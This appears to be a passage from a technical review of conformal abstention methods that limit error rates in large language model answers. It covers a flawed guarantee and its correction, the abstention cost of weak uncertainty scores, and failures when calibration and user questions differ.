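The proof behind the rule is wrong. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, by Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), including three of the original researchers, gives an exact case in which the rule exceeds its error limit. Because the error rate among answers can rise and fall as the threshold changes, adding one calibration question can greatly shift the most permissive acceptable threshold. The average error rate stayed within the limit in the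 original experiments, so the failure may be rare in practice, but the rule lacks the guarantee originally claimed for it.

The corrected method first uses separate data to find a threshold safely within the limit, then relaxes it only slightly. Suppose the safe threshold accepts half of all questions with a 2% error rate, the limit is 5%, and there are 999 calibration questions. One version of the method can then relax the threshold to accept at most 14 more of them, which raises the share answered from about 50% to 51.4%.

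Confidence bounds can also be used to set the threshold. *COIN* (2025) and *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) estimate the error rate among accepted answers and choose a threshold at which the upper bound on that rate is within the limit. Kotte tests thresholds from strictest to most permissive and stops at the first failure, which keeps the guarantee valid even when the error rate does not change steadily with the threshold. The most sensitive of three bounds yielded an acceptable threshold for only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit. None of the 80 exceeded its limit on the main test data.

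### The cost of a weak score

Many of Kotte's combinations failed because the models made too many errors. If a model is wrong on a share μ of questions and the limit among answers is α, the system must abstain on at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of them, even with a perfect score. Kotte's models got 44.1% of TriviaQA questions wrong on average, so a 10% limit requires abstaining on at least 37.9%. Withholding 38 wrong answers out of 100 leaves 62, of which about 6 are wrong. On Natural Questions, where the models were wrong 80.4% of the time, the minimum is 78.2%.

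The weaker the uncertainty score, the more questions a system must abstain on to meet an error limit. Suppose a model is wrong on 40% of questions and its uncertainty score is a random number. Conformal abstention can still keep wrong answers to 5% of all questions by answering only about 12.5% of questions. But 40% of those answers are wrong, the same rate as with no detector. If the limit were instead 5% of the answers given, the system would have to abstain on everything. With a perfect score and the original limit, conformal abstention would answer 65% of questions, including all those the model gets right.

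A developer who reports that a system meets its error limit should therefore also report how often it abstains.

### When the questions change

Calibration questions must resemble the ones users ask. Suppose half of the calibration questions are easy and half are hard, and the chosen threshold leaves errors on 2% of the easy ones and 8% of the hard ones, for an average error rate of 5%. If 90% of users' questions are hard, the error rate rises to 7.4%, and nobody could detect the increase from the original calibration set alone.

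People who ask only hard questions face an 8% rate even if the overall mix stays the same. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out that collecting more calibration data does not fix this, because the guarantee applies only to the average. A developer can set a separate threshold for each subject or level of difficulty, but each threshold needs its own calibration questions.

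Kotte tested several kinds of shift between calibration and test questions, with limits on the error rate among the answers given. When the two sets of questions came from different parts of the same dataset, such as articles from different dates, the error rate with fixed thresholds exceeded the limit in 15 of 25 cases. When they came from different datasets, such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions, it exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases. The second test was severe, since the models were wrong on at least 40% of the new questions and the limit was 10%.

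Adjusting the threshold as feedback arrived also failed in 14 of the 16 cases. However, the published formula lowers the threshold when there are too many errors, which makes this system answer more questions. Unless that is a misprint, the experiment is a poor test of adaptive thresholds.

A monitor that was given the right answer to every question, including those on which the system abstained, stayed within the limit in all 16 cases. It abstained when it could not establish that a threshold was safe. Most services get feedback on only some of the answers they give and none on those they withhold, so they would have to pay people to check a regular sample of both.

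A change to the model can also invalidate the calibration, because a new version may make different errors or vary its answers more. A cross-model score depends on two models, and a developer who uses closed commercial systems may not control when either one changes. After each update, the developer would need to rerun both models on the calibration questions and recompute the threshold.
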